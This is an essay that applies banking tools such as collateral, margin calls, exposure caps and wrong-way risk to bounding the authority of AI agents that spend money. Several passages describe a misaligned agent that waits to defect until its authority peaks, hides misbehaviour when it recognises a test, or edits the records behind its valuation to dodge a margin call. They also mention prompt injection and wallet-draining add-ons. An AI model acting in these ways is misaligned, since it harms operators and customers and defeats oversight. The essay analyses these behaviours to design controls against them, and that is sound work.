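# Collateral, margin and exposure limits as templates for bounding AI agent authority

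## How lenders guard against a counterparty that fails at the worst time

Counterparty credit risk is the risk that the other side of a contract fails before delivering everything it owes. Banks, and the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, guard against it with deposits, margin calls, limits, loan conditions and rules for winding up a failed party's contracts. Researchers now propose similar controls for AI agents, which are programs that spend money, make agreements or change computer systems on someone's behalf. The hardest case for these controls is a counterparty that tends to fail just when it owes the most, a tendency bankers call wrong-way risk.

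Electronic Data Systems (EDS), a large American computer-services company, came close to such a failure in 2002. It wanted to fix the price of shares it would later give employees. Brown (2002) reported in *EDS Bet on Its Stock Price, And Ended Up Losing Big* that the company sold its bankers put options, which gave them the right to sell EDS shares to EDS at a set price. The fee in the first deal was about 75 cents a share. EDS also signed forward contracts that obliged it to buy more shares, and by the middle of 2002 the agreed prices averaged a little over $60. That July the shares were trading at about $32, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator, so the banks could already have claimed about $30 a share. In September EDS warned that its profits would fall far short of what it had promised. The share price halved, which triggered a clause requiring EDS to settle at once. EDS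 borrowed $225 million to buy 3.7 million shares at about $60 each when the market price was $17.

The banks' claim, net of the value of those shares, was roughly $160 million, and it had grown because EDS was in trouble. The payment then made the trouble worse. GlobalCapital's *EDS Protection Blows Out On Derivatives Concerns* reports that within days the yearly price of insuring the company's debt against default rose from 2% to 5% of the insured sum, on fears that the charge would wipe out EDS's free cash flow. EDS did pay, but if it had been unable to borrow, the banks would have lost the most when the contracts were most valuable to them.

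The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019), part of the international rulebook for banks, defines two kinds of wrong-way risk. Specific wrong-way risk arises when a bank's exposure to a counterparty and that counterparty's probability of default rise together because of the nature of the transaction. General wrong-way risk arises when the probability of default moves with market-wide factors. Suppose a bank has interest-rate contracts with twenty property developers, each of which owes the bank more when rates rise. Higher rates also make the developers' own loans more expensive, so all twenty become more likely to default as their debts to the bank grow. A bank can avoid the specific kind by refusing the trade. The general kind is harder to see because each contract looks sound when a credit officer reviews it on its own.

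### The controls and what each one covers

Exposure is what one party would lose if the other failed now, before counting collateral. For a bank, it is the market value to the bank of its contracts with the counterparty, or zero if that value is negative. Contracts worth $10 million to the bank give it an exposure of $10 million. If they are worth minus $10 million, the bank owes the counterparty and has no exposure.

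Collateral is an asset that one side pledges in advance and the other may keep if the pledger fails. Government bonds worth $8 million leave $2 million of a $10 million exposure uncovered. The choice of asset matters as much as the amount. If EDS had pledged its own shares, the collateral would have lost value as the debt grew. *Counterparty credit risk* (2026), a set of guidelines for banks from the Basel Committee, warns about such collateral.

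Margin comes in two forms. Variation margin is collateral that the parties transfer regularly to cover changes in exposure that have already happened. If the bank's contracts gain $2 million in value on Tuesday, the bank calls for $2 million more. Initial margin is collateral that the bank holds against the further change in exposure that could occur while it closes a failed position. If the counterparty makes its last payment on Monday and the bank needs until Friday to replace the contracts, initial margin has to cover any loss from price moves over those four days, which are called the margin period of risk. A margin call can also trigger the failure it is meant to guard against, as when the investment firm Archegos defaulted on a call it could not meet.

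A concentration limit caps total exposure to one counterparty or a connected group of them. With a limit of $25 million, a bank that has $10 million at risk with a firm and $12 million with its sister company can take on $3 million more. The total must include every product and office, because otherwise the bank could exceed the limit even if each desk stayed under it.

A covenant is a loan term that lets the lender act if the borrower breaks it, even if the borrower hasn't missed a payment. A borrower might promise to keep $5 million in cash. If its cash falls to $4 million, the lender may ask for collateral, cut the credit line or demand repayment. Such triggers can worsen a cash shortage. The clause in the EDS contracts, which worked in a similar way, took $225 million from a company that was already short of cash.

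Close-out netting reduces all contracts with a failed party to one sum owed. Suppose the failed firm owes the bank $10 million on one contract and the bank owes it $7 million on another. Netting leaves the bank with a claim for $3 million. Otherwise, the bank might have to pay the $7 million in full and then wait with other creditors to recover a fraction of the $10 million.

### An AI agent as a counterparty

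*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that users have to give an agent access to funds, code or credentials before anyone can verify the result, much as a lender hands over money before knowing whether the borrower will repay. However, the agent does not borrow from its operator, the person or firm that deploys it and answers for it. The agent's authority is the money, credentials and permitted actions that it can use without fresh approval.

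*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, distinguishes four levels of agent authority. At the first, the software only gives advice. At the second, it carries out transaction types that people have approved beforehand, within strict limits. At the third, a delegated agent acts freely within a policy, and people review its work from time to time. At the fourth, a fully autonomous agent runs a portfolio with no human check on single transactions. For a delegated agent, the gap between two reviews resembles the margin period of risk, because losses can continue until the next review. This comparison is an inference that the survey does not make.

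Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, carry the parallel further. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names. Banks compute the expected loss on a loan as

probability of default × share lost on default × exposure at default,

so a 2% chance of losing 40% of $1 million costs $8,000 on average. For an agent, Nagaraj and Lee multiply the probability of a harmful action, the severity of the harm and the "blast radius", meaning all the accounts, records or dollars that the action can reach. Severity falls with the chance that someone detects the harm in time and can repair it. Permissions that the agent has never used belong in the blast radius, as an undrawn credit line belongs in a bank's exposure, because an attack may activate them.

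If each step carries a chance h of a harmful action, the chance of at least one in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h at 0.1%, that is 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200, so longer unsupervised runs mean more risk. (Nagaraj and Lee describe the growth as faster than proportional; by their own formula it is slightly slower.)

Multiplying three averages to estimate expected loss is safe only if the quantities vary independently. An attack changes all three at once by inducing harmful actions, suppressing the logs that would reveal them and widening the agent's access. In a simulation where attacks hit 3% of episodes, Nagaraj and Lee found an expected loss 2.1 times the product of the separate averages, and attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of episodes. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the result supports the claim that multiplying averages underestimates the loss, but it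 is weak evidence of how large the error is.

An agent can fail by accident, because an outsider attacks it, or because it is misaligned, meaning its aims conflict with its operator's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives ordinary examples of accidents among agents that deal across company boundaries. An agent may close a deal after its operator has withdrawn permission, because the signal arrives late, or two agents may attach different meanings to the same term. Such an error costs more on a day when the agent controls more money, but nothing about the error makes it more likely on that day.

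Mao and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in text that the agent reads, and malicious add-ons that drain an agent's wallet. In both cases the attacker chooses when to strike, but still has to find a way in and learn what the agent can spend.

Strategically timed failure is misbehaviour that an agent delays until its authority lets it gain the most. This is the only kind of failure in which the agent chooses the timing. It does not need to break in, because it already holds the credentials, and it may know the limits on its authority. Suppose an agent controls $1,000 on 99 days out of 100 and $100,000 on the remaining day. An accident on a random day puts $1,990 at risk on average. An agent that waits for the remaining day puts $100,000 at risk, about fifty times as much, although its average authority is the same.

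Waiting also makes the track record that lenders rely on less informative. A thousand clean transactions suggest a low rate of accidents, but an agent waiting for the right moment to cheat would have the same record. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) presents an economic model in which a good reputation can strengthen discipline or raise the temptation to cheat, depending partly on the size of the deposit and the cost of locking it up. Nagaraj and Lee add that a system able to recognise a test may behave differently during it. They see no equivalent in banking, though a borrower that tidies its accounts just before a reporting date is fairly close.

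A misaligned agent looks like a purer case of specific wrong-way risk than EDS, though the comparison is again an inference. At EDS, a falling share price increased both the debt and the risk of default. With a misaligned agent, the exposure itself gives the agent a reason to fail. A bank could have weakened the link at EDS by writing a different contract, but an operator has to reduce either the agent's authority or what the agent can gain by abusing it.

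### Which agent control copies which credit control

Published work on agents matches lending practice most closely on collateral. Hua and colleagues compare escrow and collateral for agents to margin and clearing houses in financial markets, and they include both escrow and collateral in the Agentic Risk Standard, their settlement rules for paid agent work. In escrow, a third party holds funds and releases them only when stated conditions are met. A stake is a deposit that an agent or its operator posts and forfeits after proven misconduct, a penalty called slashing. *AgentCity* (2026) gives a rule for sizing the stake based on the value at risk, the probability of detection and the share forfeited.

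A badly chosen stake can repeat the EDS problem. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (2025) proposes, among other deposits, one made up of governance tokens, which typically carry votes over a platform's rules. If misconduct by a critical agent drove down the price of those tokens, the deposit would lose value just when victims had a claim on it. The same design also has the closest equivalent to a margin top-up, because an agent that has lost its whole stake may be barred until it posts a new one. But the agent posts the new stake after misconduct, whereas variation margin is adjusted daily as exposure changes.

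An operator can instead reduce an agent's authority. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes permission tiers with rising budget ceilings, which an agent reaches by passing audits. The agent's certification decays with time, so its ceiling drops unless it passes again, and a failed spot check demotes it immediately. Unlike a margin call, the decay is triggered by the certificate's age rather than by growth in exposure. The tiers are staged permissions, meaning that authority is granted in steps, each conditional on a test or record, and withdrawn on a trigger. Like covenants, they give the operator a right to act before a loss.

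To let an operator end the relationship with an agent, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) includes limits on session keys, which are short-lived signing credentials, and recommends revoking or pausing authority after a severe anomaly. The agent can act within set bounds until its key expires or the operator cancels it.

Agents that run on the same underlying model create concentration risk, because one fault can reach all of them. Nagaraj and Lee argue that adding more such agents does not spread the risk, and they want limits on shared dependence on any single model. Some actions are also irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects without unacceptable losses. Nagaraj and Lee favour making the most dangerous of these impossible for the agent to take. A cap on the number or size of irreversible actions is a weaker measure, inferred here from lenders' exposure limits.

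| Credit control | Counterpart for AI agents | Published proposal or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral | Escrowed funds, or a stake open to slashing | Published, with the financial parallel drawn: Hua and colleagues; stake sizing in *AgentCity* |
| Margin calls | A larger deposit, or less authority, as exposure grows | Inference; re-staking after a loss and authority that decays with time are published, in *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets*, and by Baxi |
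| Covenants | Staged permissions | Control published by Baxi; the parallel is an inference |
| Lenders' termination rights | Revocable credentials | Control published in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*; the parallel is an inference |
| Concentration limits | Caps on agents that share a model, and on irreversible actions | Limits on shared models published by Nagaraj and Lee; a cap on irreversible actions is an inference |
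| Close-out netting | Offsetting what agents owe one another | Inference |

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

With a formal model, researchers can state the logic of a control exactly and prove that a deposit of a certain size deters an agent that values money and expects detection. They need other evidence to establish whether a real agent fits that description. Simulations let researchers vary many conditions at once and watch the rules interact, but simulated agents fail in the ways their programmers have specified.

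Statistical studies of loans can measure how covenants and collateral correlate with later conduct across many real borrowers. But lenders choose which borrowers get strict terms, so a correlation may reflect that choice rather than the effect of the terms. The findings may also apply poorly to AI agents, which do not fear bankruptcy as firms do. Reports on financial collapses show how controls failed step by step when exposure and the risk of default rose together. They cannot show how often controls fail, because crises that a control prevented rarely get an inquiry.

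Live payment systems show that engineers can build a control and that businesses will use it. Some are more mature than others. As of early 2026, Mao and colleagues counted Stripe and Tempo's Machine Payments Protocol as live, while the escrow functions of a rival protocol from the crypto exchange OKX were still to come. Normal operation also reveals little about misaligned agents, because one may never have used the system.

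Tests and incidents involving AI agents are the only direct evidence of how these agents behave when they have authority. Testers can present the same temptation many times under controlled conditions, but an agent may resist it because it recognises the test. An incident proves that a failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is. A long period without incidents is weak evidence against strategically timed failure, because an agent waiting for more authority would also avoid causing incidents.

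## How margin is calculated, and what timed failure does to the calculation

A lender that holds collateral loses money only if the counterparty fails, and then only on the part of the exposure that the collateral does not cover. Write X for the exposure, C for the value of the collateral, and D for a number that equals 1 if the counterparty fails and 0 if it doesn't. Then

expected loss = E[max(X − C, 0) × D],

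where E means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The maximum keeps surplus collateral from counting as a gain, because the lender has to give the surplus back. (The formula assumes that the lender recovers nothing beyond the collateral. If it usually recovers 40% of the remainder, the result shrinks by 40%.)

If p is the probability of failure, the expected loss equals p times the average uncovered exposure in the cases where the counterparty fails. Such cases are rare, so a bank would rather use the average over all cases, which it can estimate from market prices. It can do this safely if exposure and failure are independent. The expected loss then splits into two factors:

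expected loss = p × E[max(X − C, 0)].

*Accelerated Computations of Sensitivities for xVA* (2022) describes independence as a common simplification that is not always warranted, since the same risk factors may drive both exposure and default. Without independence, the right-hand side needs an extra term, the covariance between uncovered exposure and failure. Under wrong-way risk this covariance is positive, so the simpler formula gives too low a figure. Nagaraj and Lee's product of averages for AI agents went wrong in the same way when attacks moved all the quantities together.

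Banks use the formula mainly to price derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The credit valuation adjustment, or CVA, is the amount a bank takes off the value of its derivatives because the counterparty might default. Glasserman and Yang (2015), in *Bounding Wrong-Way Risk in Measuring Counterparty Risk*, write it as

CVA = E[(1 − R) × V⁺(τ) × 1{τ ≤ T}].

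Here τ is the time of default, T is the end of the period considered, and R is the share the bank recovers. V⁺(τ) is the bank's discounted exposure at default after netting and collateral, or zero if the bank owes money. The last factor is 1 if default comes before T and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a counterparty has a 2% chance of defaulting in each of the next three years, the bank's average exposure in those years is $1 million, $1.5 million and $1 million, and the bank would recover 40% of its exposure in a default. If default is independent of exposure, the CVA is 0.6 × 2% × $3.5 million, or $42,000. If the counterparty tends to default when the exposure is twice its average, the CVA is $84,000, although neither the default probability nor the average exposure has changed.

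### A margin call from revaluation to close-out

Suppose a bank revalues its contracts on Monday evening at that day's prices, finds that they have gained $2 million since the last margin payment, and asks its counterparty for that sum. Under the Basel Committee's *Margin requirements*, the main international standard for derivatives that do not pass through a clearing house, this payment, called variation margin, must cover the whole exposure. The parties may skip only transfers of up to €500,000.

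The counterparty checks the figure before it pays. *Counterparty Risk and the Impact of Collateralization in CDS Contracts* (2011) divides the process into computation, negotiation, verification and settlement, which the parties usually complete within one day. But many of these contracts have no public price, so the counterparty may answer that the contracts have gained only $1 million. The standard therefore requires both sides to agree on a dispute procedure before they trade. The Basel Committee's *Internal models method for counterparty credit risk* also sets a penalty for disputes at banks that model their own exposure. If more than two disputes in two quarters, even over trivial sums, outlast the margin period of risk, the bank must at least double the minimum period in its model for the next two quarters.

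If the counterparty doesn't pay, the bank has to find out whether the counterparty disputes the figure, made a clerical mistake or has run out of money. The contract may allow a short grace period. After that the bank can give notice of default, but a faulty notice could put the bank itself in breach.

The bank then begins close-out: it ends the contracts, works out what the counterparty owes, sells the collateral and replaces the trades it still needs. Most such contracts use the Master Agreement of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body. *Collateral Margining in Arbitrage-Free Counterparty Valuation Adjustment including Re-Hypotecation and Netting* (2011) explains that the agreement bases the sum owed on the cost of replacing the trades or on their economic equivalent. Margin calls use the midpoint between buying and selling prices, but a bank replacing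 a trade must pay the price a dealer quotes. The collateral can therefore fall short even if the counterparty met every earlier call.

Selling the collateral also takes time. *CVA for Bilateral Counterparty Risk under Alternative Settlement Conventions* (2013) notes that a bankruptcy court may freeze the assets, for example, and that the holder may reasonably wait for a better price if the default happens during a crisis. It puts the whole margin period of risk at about two weeks. *CCP Cleared or Bilateral CSA Trades with Initial/Variation Margins* (2014) uses five days for trades through a clearing house and ten for trades between two firms.

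For banks that model their own exposure, the Basel minimum for the margin period of risk is ten business days for most contracts that the parties revalue daily. It rises to twenty if the collateral is hard to sell, if the trades are hard to replace or if the group of contracts the bank can net has more than 5,000 trades. The minimum is also longer when the parties exchange margin less often. Exchanging it every five business days adds four days, because the counterparty could have stopped paying just after the last exchange.

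### How much initial margin is enough

Initial margin has to cover the change in the contracts' value during the margin period of risk. *Multi-Layer Deep xVA* (2025) defines initial margin by a risk measure, such as value at risk or expected shortfall. Value at risk at 99% is the loss the bank would exceed in only one period out of a hundred. Expected shortfall is the average loss in that worst 1% of periods, so it also reflects how large those losses are.

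The international standard for uncleared derivatives uses the value-at-risk approach. Initial margin must cover the increase in exposure over ten days with 99% confidence, based on historical data that include a period of serious financial stress. Suppose the daily changes in a portfolio's value are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100,000. Over ten days the standard deviation is √10 × $100,000, or about $316,000. The initial margin is 2.33 times that, or about $736,000. If close-out took twenty days, the same method would give about $1.04 million.

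Firms without an approved model can use a fixed schedule instead, starting from 15% of the face value for equity contracts and 6% for foreign exchange. Whichever method they use, the firm that receives the margin must keep it apart from its own assets, and it can't accept securities that the counterparty issued. EDS's own shares would not have qualified. Basel Committee and IOSCO's *Review of the implementation of margin requirements for non-centrally cleared derivatives* (2025) reported no material problems with the standard and proposed no changes. (IOSCO is the international body of securities regulators.)

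The 99% refers to all ten-day periods, whether or not a counterparty defaulted in them. If defaults come at random, initial margin should be enough in about 99 defaults out of 100, but if counterparties tend to default in the worst 1% of periods, the margin may fall short almost every time.

Archegos shows how large the error can be. The Basel Committee's *Guidelines for counterparty credit risk management* (2024) report that forecast potential exposure was less than a tenth of the loss banks suffered in the close-out. One broker-dealer's model had projected no shortfall in variation margin, but the shortfall exceeded $1 billion. The error came from understating the effect of selling large, concentrated positions, not from an unusually long close-out period. The usual models also omit the possibility that a price jump causes both the margin call and the default. Archegos was an extreme case,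 so it is poor evidence of how wrong such forecasts usually are.

### The 1.4 multiplier

Basel's capital rules set how much of their own money banks must hold against losses. Under these rules, a bank with an approved model estimates its average exposure to a counterparty at a series of future dates. No estimate may be lower than the one for an earlier date. The bank averages the results over the first year and, to allow for dependence, multiplies by a factor called alpha, normally 1.4. An average of $10 million counts as an exposure of $14 million.

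A bank that wants to estimate its own alpha first simulates its exposures to all counterparties together, including the links between market moves and defaults, and works out the capital it needs. It then repeats the calculation as if each exposure were a loan of a fixed amount equal to its average. Alpha is the first result divided by the second, with a minimum of 1.2. Alpha therefore covers what a bank misses when it replaces uncertain and related exposures with fixed averages. Supervisors can demand more than 1.4 if a bank has few counterparties, heavy general wrong-way risk or contracts that tend to gain value together.

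Basel treats some specific wrong-way risk differently. If a company has sold options on its own shares, the bank must take those contracts out of the netting calculation and value them as if the shares had already collapsed, rather than apply alpha to an average. The exposure on the EDS contracts would then have been about $60 a share, compared with $43 when the market price was $17. The Basel Committee requires this only where the counterparty has a legal connection to the company whose shares or debt underlie the contract. For a misaligned agent, the equivalent would be to assume that it fails when its authority is highest, although this extension of the rule is an inference.

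### Modelling the link between exposure and default

Banks can observe market prices every day and infer default probabilities from the cost of insuring a company's debt, but they have few observations of exposure and default together. A counterparty usually defaults once, if ever, and each default gives one reading of the exposure at default. Earlier defaults involved other firms with other contracts. Glasserman and Yang say that the joint distribution of exposure and default is generally unavailable because data are limited, so the modeller must make an assumption about it.

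The usual approach starts with the hazard rate, the chance of default in the next short interval given that the counterparty has survived so far. *Pricing Financial Derivatives Subject to Counterparty Risk and Credit Value Adjustment* (2018) proposes correlating hazard rates or credit spreads with the share prices, commodity prices and other market factors that a bank simulates. *CVA and Wrong Way Risk* makes the hazard rate depend on variables the bank already simulates and tests the method on portfolios of 25 contracts. In such a model, a foreign bank's hazard rate might rise from 2% to 4% a year as its currency weakens.

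Hazard-rate models suit a firm whose health declines along with the market. Models in which the hazard rate rises smoothly with exposure fit strategically timed failure less well. An agent waiting for a large balance would have a hazard rate near zero until its authority reached some threshold, and then a very high one. A modeler could include such a jump, but couldn't estimate the threshold from records of days when the agent's authority was below it.

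Another method uses a copula, a formula that joins two probability distributions and sets how closely the two variables move together. *Disentangling wrong-way risk* (2016) lists earlier work that combined copulas with hazard-rate models for credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default. The common Gaussian copula measures the link with a single correlation between −1 and 1. Glasserman and Yang tried it on a currency contract between an American bank and a foreign bank, where a fall in the foreign currency would raise both the exposure and the risk of default. Even at the highest correlation, the CVA was no more than about two and a half times its value under independence. The CVA could go much higher when they let the dependence take any form.

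To find that upper limit, they kept the exposure model and the default probabilities fixed and searched for the worst way of combining them. Suppose a bank simulates 1,000 possible paths for its exposure. It draws up a table with a row for each path, a column for each possible default date, and a column for no default. Each cell holds the probability of that path together with that default date. Every row must add up to 1/1,000, and every column to the known probability of default on that date. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the cell values that produce the largest expected loss. *Wrong-Way Bounds in Counterparty Credit Risk Management* (2015) applies the same idea to the average loss in the worst cases instead of the CVA.

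Glasserman and Yang consider the worst case too conservative for everyday use, so they also add a penalty for moving away from independence. In one example, the CVA rose from $11,241 under independence to $62,659 with a weak penalty, a factor of 5.6. At the time, Basel's standard method for CVA assumed independence and multiplied the result by 1.4. Choosing the penalty still requires judgement, although a bank can check the choice against the observed correlation between a market price and the counterparty's credit spread.

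They soften the worst case because it is unlikely to occur in practice. That is sensible for a company, which rarely times its bankruptcy to do its bank the most harm. Neither author discusses AI, but the worst case is a reasonable starting assumption for an agent that can time its failure.

### An agent that waits for the high days

Suppose an agent controls $10,000 on 90% of days and $200,000 on the other 10%. It fails on 1% of days, and each time it loses everything it controls that day. Its average authority is $29,000, so if the failures are randomly timed, the expected loss is 1% of that, or $290 a day.

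Now suppose that the agent still fails on 1% of all days, but only on high days, so it fails on one high day in ten. The expected loss is 1% of $200,000, or $2,000. This is a small version of Glasserman and Yang's table, with two rows for the amount of authority and two columns for failure and no failure. The cells change, but the row and column totals stay the same. To get from $290 to $2,000, the operator would need a multiplier of 6.9. A multiplier of 1.4 would give $406.

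| Control | Expected loss, random timing | Expected loss, high days only | Largest loss from one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $290 | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Collateral of $29,000 | $171 | $1,710 | $171,000 |
| Cap of $50,000, no collateral | $140 | $500 | $50,000 |

Collateral of $29,000 matches the agent's average authority. On low days it covers the possible loss nearly three times over, but the surplus can't be used on other days. On high days it leaves $171,000 uncovered. With random timing, only one failure in ten happens on a high day, so the expected uncovered loss is 1% × 10% × $171,000, or $171. With timed failure, every failure happens on a high day, and the expected uncovered loss is $1,710. The collateral removes 41% of the expected loss in the random case and 14.5% in the timed case. In the timed case, it covers $290 of the $2,000 expected loss, which is the amount the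 operator would have predicted by assuming independence, and leaves uncovered the $1,710 that timing adds.

A higher confidence level does not reliably fix this. If the operator set collateral at the 99th percentile of the agent's daily authority, it would hold $200,000 and cover every loss. But if high days came only once in 200, the 99th percentile would be $10,000, and an agent that waited for a high day would leave $190,000 uncovered.

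With a cap of $50,000, the agent controls $10,000 on low days and $50,000 on high ones. The expected loss is $140 if timing is random and $500 if the agent fails only on high days. If the chance of failure is p, the expected loss can't exceed p × $50,000, however exposure and failure are related. The operator doesn't need to know p to limit the loss from one failure, because no failure can cost more than $50,000. Collateral gives a similar guarantee only if something else limits the exposure. To reduce the expected loss from timed failure to $500 with a fixed deposit, someone would have to lock up $150,000 every day.

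With the cap, on one day in ten the agent can't do $150,000 worth of work without fresh approval. The cap also has to cover everything the agent can spend before someone notices a problem. If the agent receives a new $50,000 each day and nobody checks for four days, the loss can reach $200,000 again. The example also keeps the chance of failure at 1%, although a deposit might lower it by deterring misconduct.

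### What a margin call on an agent would require

Collateral that always matched the agent's authority would remove the loss under either timing. It would be $10,000 on low days and rise to $200,000 before each high day. A bank can't stop market prices from moving while it waits for variation margin, but an operator can withhold the extra $190,000 of authority until the collateral arrives. The rest of this comparison between margin calls and agents is an inference from the financial rules.

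The operator would need a current valuation of the agent's authority. Money in an account is easy to count, but a credential that allows an agent to delete a customer database has no market price. The operator could follow the ISDA method and estimate the cost of replacing whatever the agent could destroy, including through permissions it has not used. The operator would also have to update the figure whenever the agent's authority changed, because a valuation at midnight would miss $200,000 that arrived in the morning and left by evening. If the agent could edit the records behind the valuation, it could understate its authority and avoid the margin call.

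Someone must also be able to pay a margin call. If the agent pays from its operator's account, it only moves the operator's own money. That can protect a customer if the money goes to an escrow account beyond the operator's control, but it doesn't protect the operator from its own losses. For that, an outsider, such as an insurer or the agent's developer, would have to pay. If no outsider will, the operator can only reduce the agent's authority. The payer's money must also be safe from the agent. A company that lets an agent run its whole treasury might be unable to pay just when the agent fails, which would recreate the problem that Basel avoids by refusing a counterparty's own securities as collateral.

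Close-out has to take less time than the agent needs to cause a serious loss. Ten business days may be enough to replace a bankrupt firm's contracts, but an agent that sends a $1,000 payment every second would spend $200,000 in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. A grace period, which gives an honest firm time to find cash, would give a misaligned agent a warning and time to act on it. The operator would do better to suspend the agent's authority when making the margin call and settle any dispute afterwards.

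The equivalent of initial margin would be the most that the agent could spend between the last check and the moment its credentials stop working. If the agent can spend at most $1,000 a minute and the operator needs ten minutes to notice a problem and cancel its access, the margin would be $10,000. The agent's past spending would be a poor guide to this figure, as would a clean record. The Basel Committee advises banks to rehearse close-outs and to build manual kill switches into critical payment systems. A person may reach the switch too late to stop a fast agent's payments unless they first wait in a queue where the operator can still cancel them.

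## When a deposit deters misconduct: models of bonds and stakes

A deposit can compensate the victim of misconduct, and it can deter the depositor from misconduct. In the calculations so far, which dealt only with compensation, collateral of $29,000 reduced the loss from a failure but left the chance of failure at 1%. To compensate the victim in full, the deposit must be at least as large as the loss, and the victim must receive it. To deter misconduct, the expected forfeiture must exceed what the depositor would gain from it, and it doesn't matter who receives the money.

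The deposit needed to deter theft can differ from the deposit needed to compensate the victim. Suppose an agent can steal data that it could sell for $10,000, and the theft would cost a customer $1 million. If the customer discovers half of such thefts, an agent with a $50,000 deposit forfeits $25,000 per theft on average. That exceeds the $10,000 gain, so the deposit deters the theft, but it covers only 5% of the customer's loss. Now suppose the agent can take $100,000 in cash and hide it, and the customer discovers a quarter of such thefts. A $100,000 deposit fully repays the customer for each theft discovered, but the agent still profits on average because it expects to forfeit only $25,000 per theft.

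### Employees' bonds and injurers who cannot pay

The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler made the classical case for using deposits to deter misconduct in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). To deter bribery, they proposed that officials post a bond when they take the job, collect the interest as part of their salary, and get the bond back when they retire. Officials dismissed for corruption would lose it. If a bribe is worth $20,000 and the chance of being caught is 25%, the bond has to exceed $80,000. At 5% interest, it would earn the official $4,000 a year, so an honest official loses nothing by posting it.

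The date of repayment matters because an official who got the bond back a year early would have nothing to lose in the last year. Who keeps a forfeited bond also matters, because an employer that keeps it can profit from a false accusation.

Becker and Stigler's scheme needs a depositor who can afford the bond. Steven Shavell examined people who can't pay for the harm they cause in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets could cause a $5 million accident. A precaution costing $100,000 would cut the chance of the accident from 10% to 5%, which makes it worth buying because it would save $250,000 in expected harm. But the firm can't lose more than $1 million, so its expected saving is only $50,000, and it wouldn't buy the precaution. A deposit of $1 million would stop the firm from moving its assets out of reach before a court ruled, but wouldn't make it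 act as if $5 million were at stake. If regulators demanded a $5 million deposit, the firm would have to leave the business or find an insurer to guarantee the deposit.

An AI agent that owns nothing is an extreme case of Shavell's problem. Any deposit has to come from someone else, or from money that someone has given the agent.

### Reputation as something to steal with

*Tempting the Agent* applies the theory of bonds to an agent that sells a service repeatedly. The agent's reputation consists of a score, which measures how well customers rate it, and a maturity, which measures how much evidence supports the score. These determine the volume v, the value that customers entrust to the agent in one period. Volume increases with both, and a high score adds more volume when maturity is also high.

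In each period the agent either works honestly or defects. If it defects, it takes what it can and starts again with a poor reputation. Its payoff for that period is

(θ − κS)v − κR.

Here θ is the share of the entrusted value that the agent can take, κS is its stake as a share of the volume, and κR is the fixed cost of getting back into business. If the agent works honestly, it earns a fee f on each unit of volume. It also pays for the quality of its work and bears the cost of locking up the stake, since it could have used the money elsewhere. If each unit of stake costs a per period, honest work pays

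fv − aκSv − cost of quality.

Setting the cost of quality to zero and subtracting the second payoff from the first gives the one-period gain from defecting:

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR.

The factor (1 − a) appears because a defecting agent loses the stake but avoids the cost of keeping it locked up. If the bracket is positive, defection pays once the volume exceeds κR divided by the bracket. To rule out defection at every volume up to a maximum V, the stake must be at least

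(θ − f − κR/V) / (1 − a).

This is the model's one-period staking threshold. It rises with the share the agent can take and falls with the fee and the cost of restarting.

Suppose the agent can take half of what customers entrust to it, earns a 5% fee and pays 0.1 to restart. Each unit of stake costs 0.02 per period, and the maximum volume is 1.

| Stake as a share of volume | Volume above which defection pays | Value the agent can take at that volume | Loss left if victims receive the stake |
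|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Above 0.357 | Never | None | None |

A stake of 0.3 prevents defection by every agent whose volume stays below 0.64. But if an agent's volume is still growing, the stake only postpones defection until the exposure is nearly three times as large. Even if the victims receive the whole stake, they still lose slightly more than they would have at the earlier defection with no stake. If the stake goes elsewhere, they lose the full 0.32. An operator who sees no misconduct at a volume of 0.5 might conclude that the stake works and entrust the agent with more.

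The necessary stake is larger when good service is costly to the agent, because an agent that defects also avoids that cost. If the cost is 0.02 per period at full volume, the stake rises from 0.357 to 0.378.

### When temptation rises with reputation

The one-period comparison leaves out the income an agent gives up by ruining its reputation. The full model adds this income, discounted by a factor β. If β is 0.8, a payment in the next period is worth 80% of the same payment now. β is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often, because the agent waits less time for its next fee.

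One might expect a better reputation always to make an agent more honest, since it has more future business to lose. But a better reputation also brings in more that the agent can steal. If reputation changes very slowly, the balance between these effects depends on a simple comparison. An agent that stays honest earns f − aκS per unit of volume in every period, which is worth (f − aκS)/(1 − β) in total. An agent that defects gets θ − κS per unit, once. Temptation therefore rises with reputation if

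(θ − κS)(1 − β) > f − aκS,

and falls with reputation if the inequality is reversed.

With the numbers above and no stake, the switch happens at β = 0.9. At 0.95, the future fees on each unit of volume are worth 1.00 and the agent can steal only 0.50, so a growing reputation makes it more trustworthy. At 0.8, the fees are worth only 0.25, so each new customer increases the temptation to steal.

Even when temptation is rising, defection may not yet be profitable, because the agent still has to cover the cost of restarting. Suppose β is 0.8 and an agent that restarts attracts a volume of 0.01. Under the model's formula for slow-changing reputation, defection with no stake is then profitable above a volume of 0.39, compared with 0.22 in the one-period comparison. A stake of 0.1 raises this threshold to 0.61, and a stake above about 0.17 rules out defection altogether. Future income roughly halves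 the stake the operator needs, but a stake that is too small still delays the theft until the exposure is larger.

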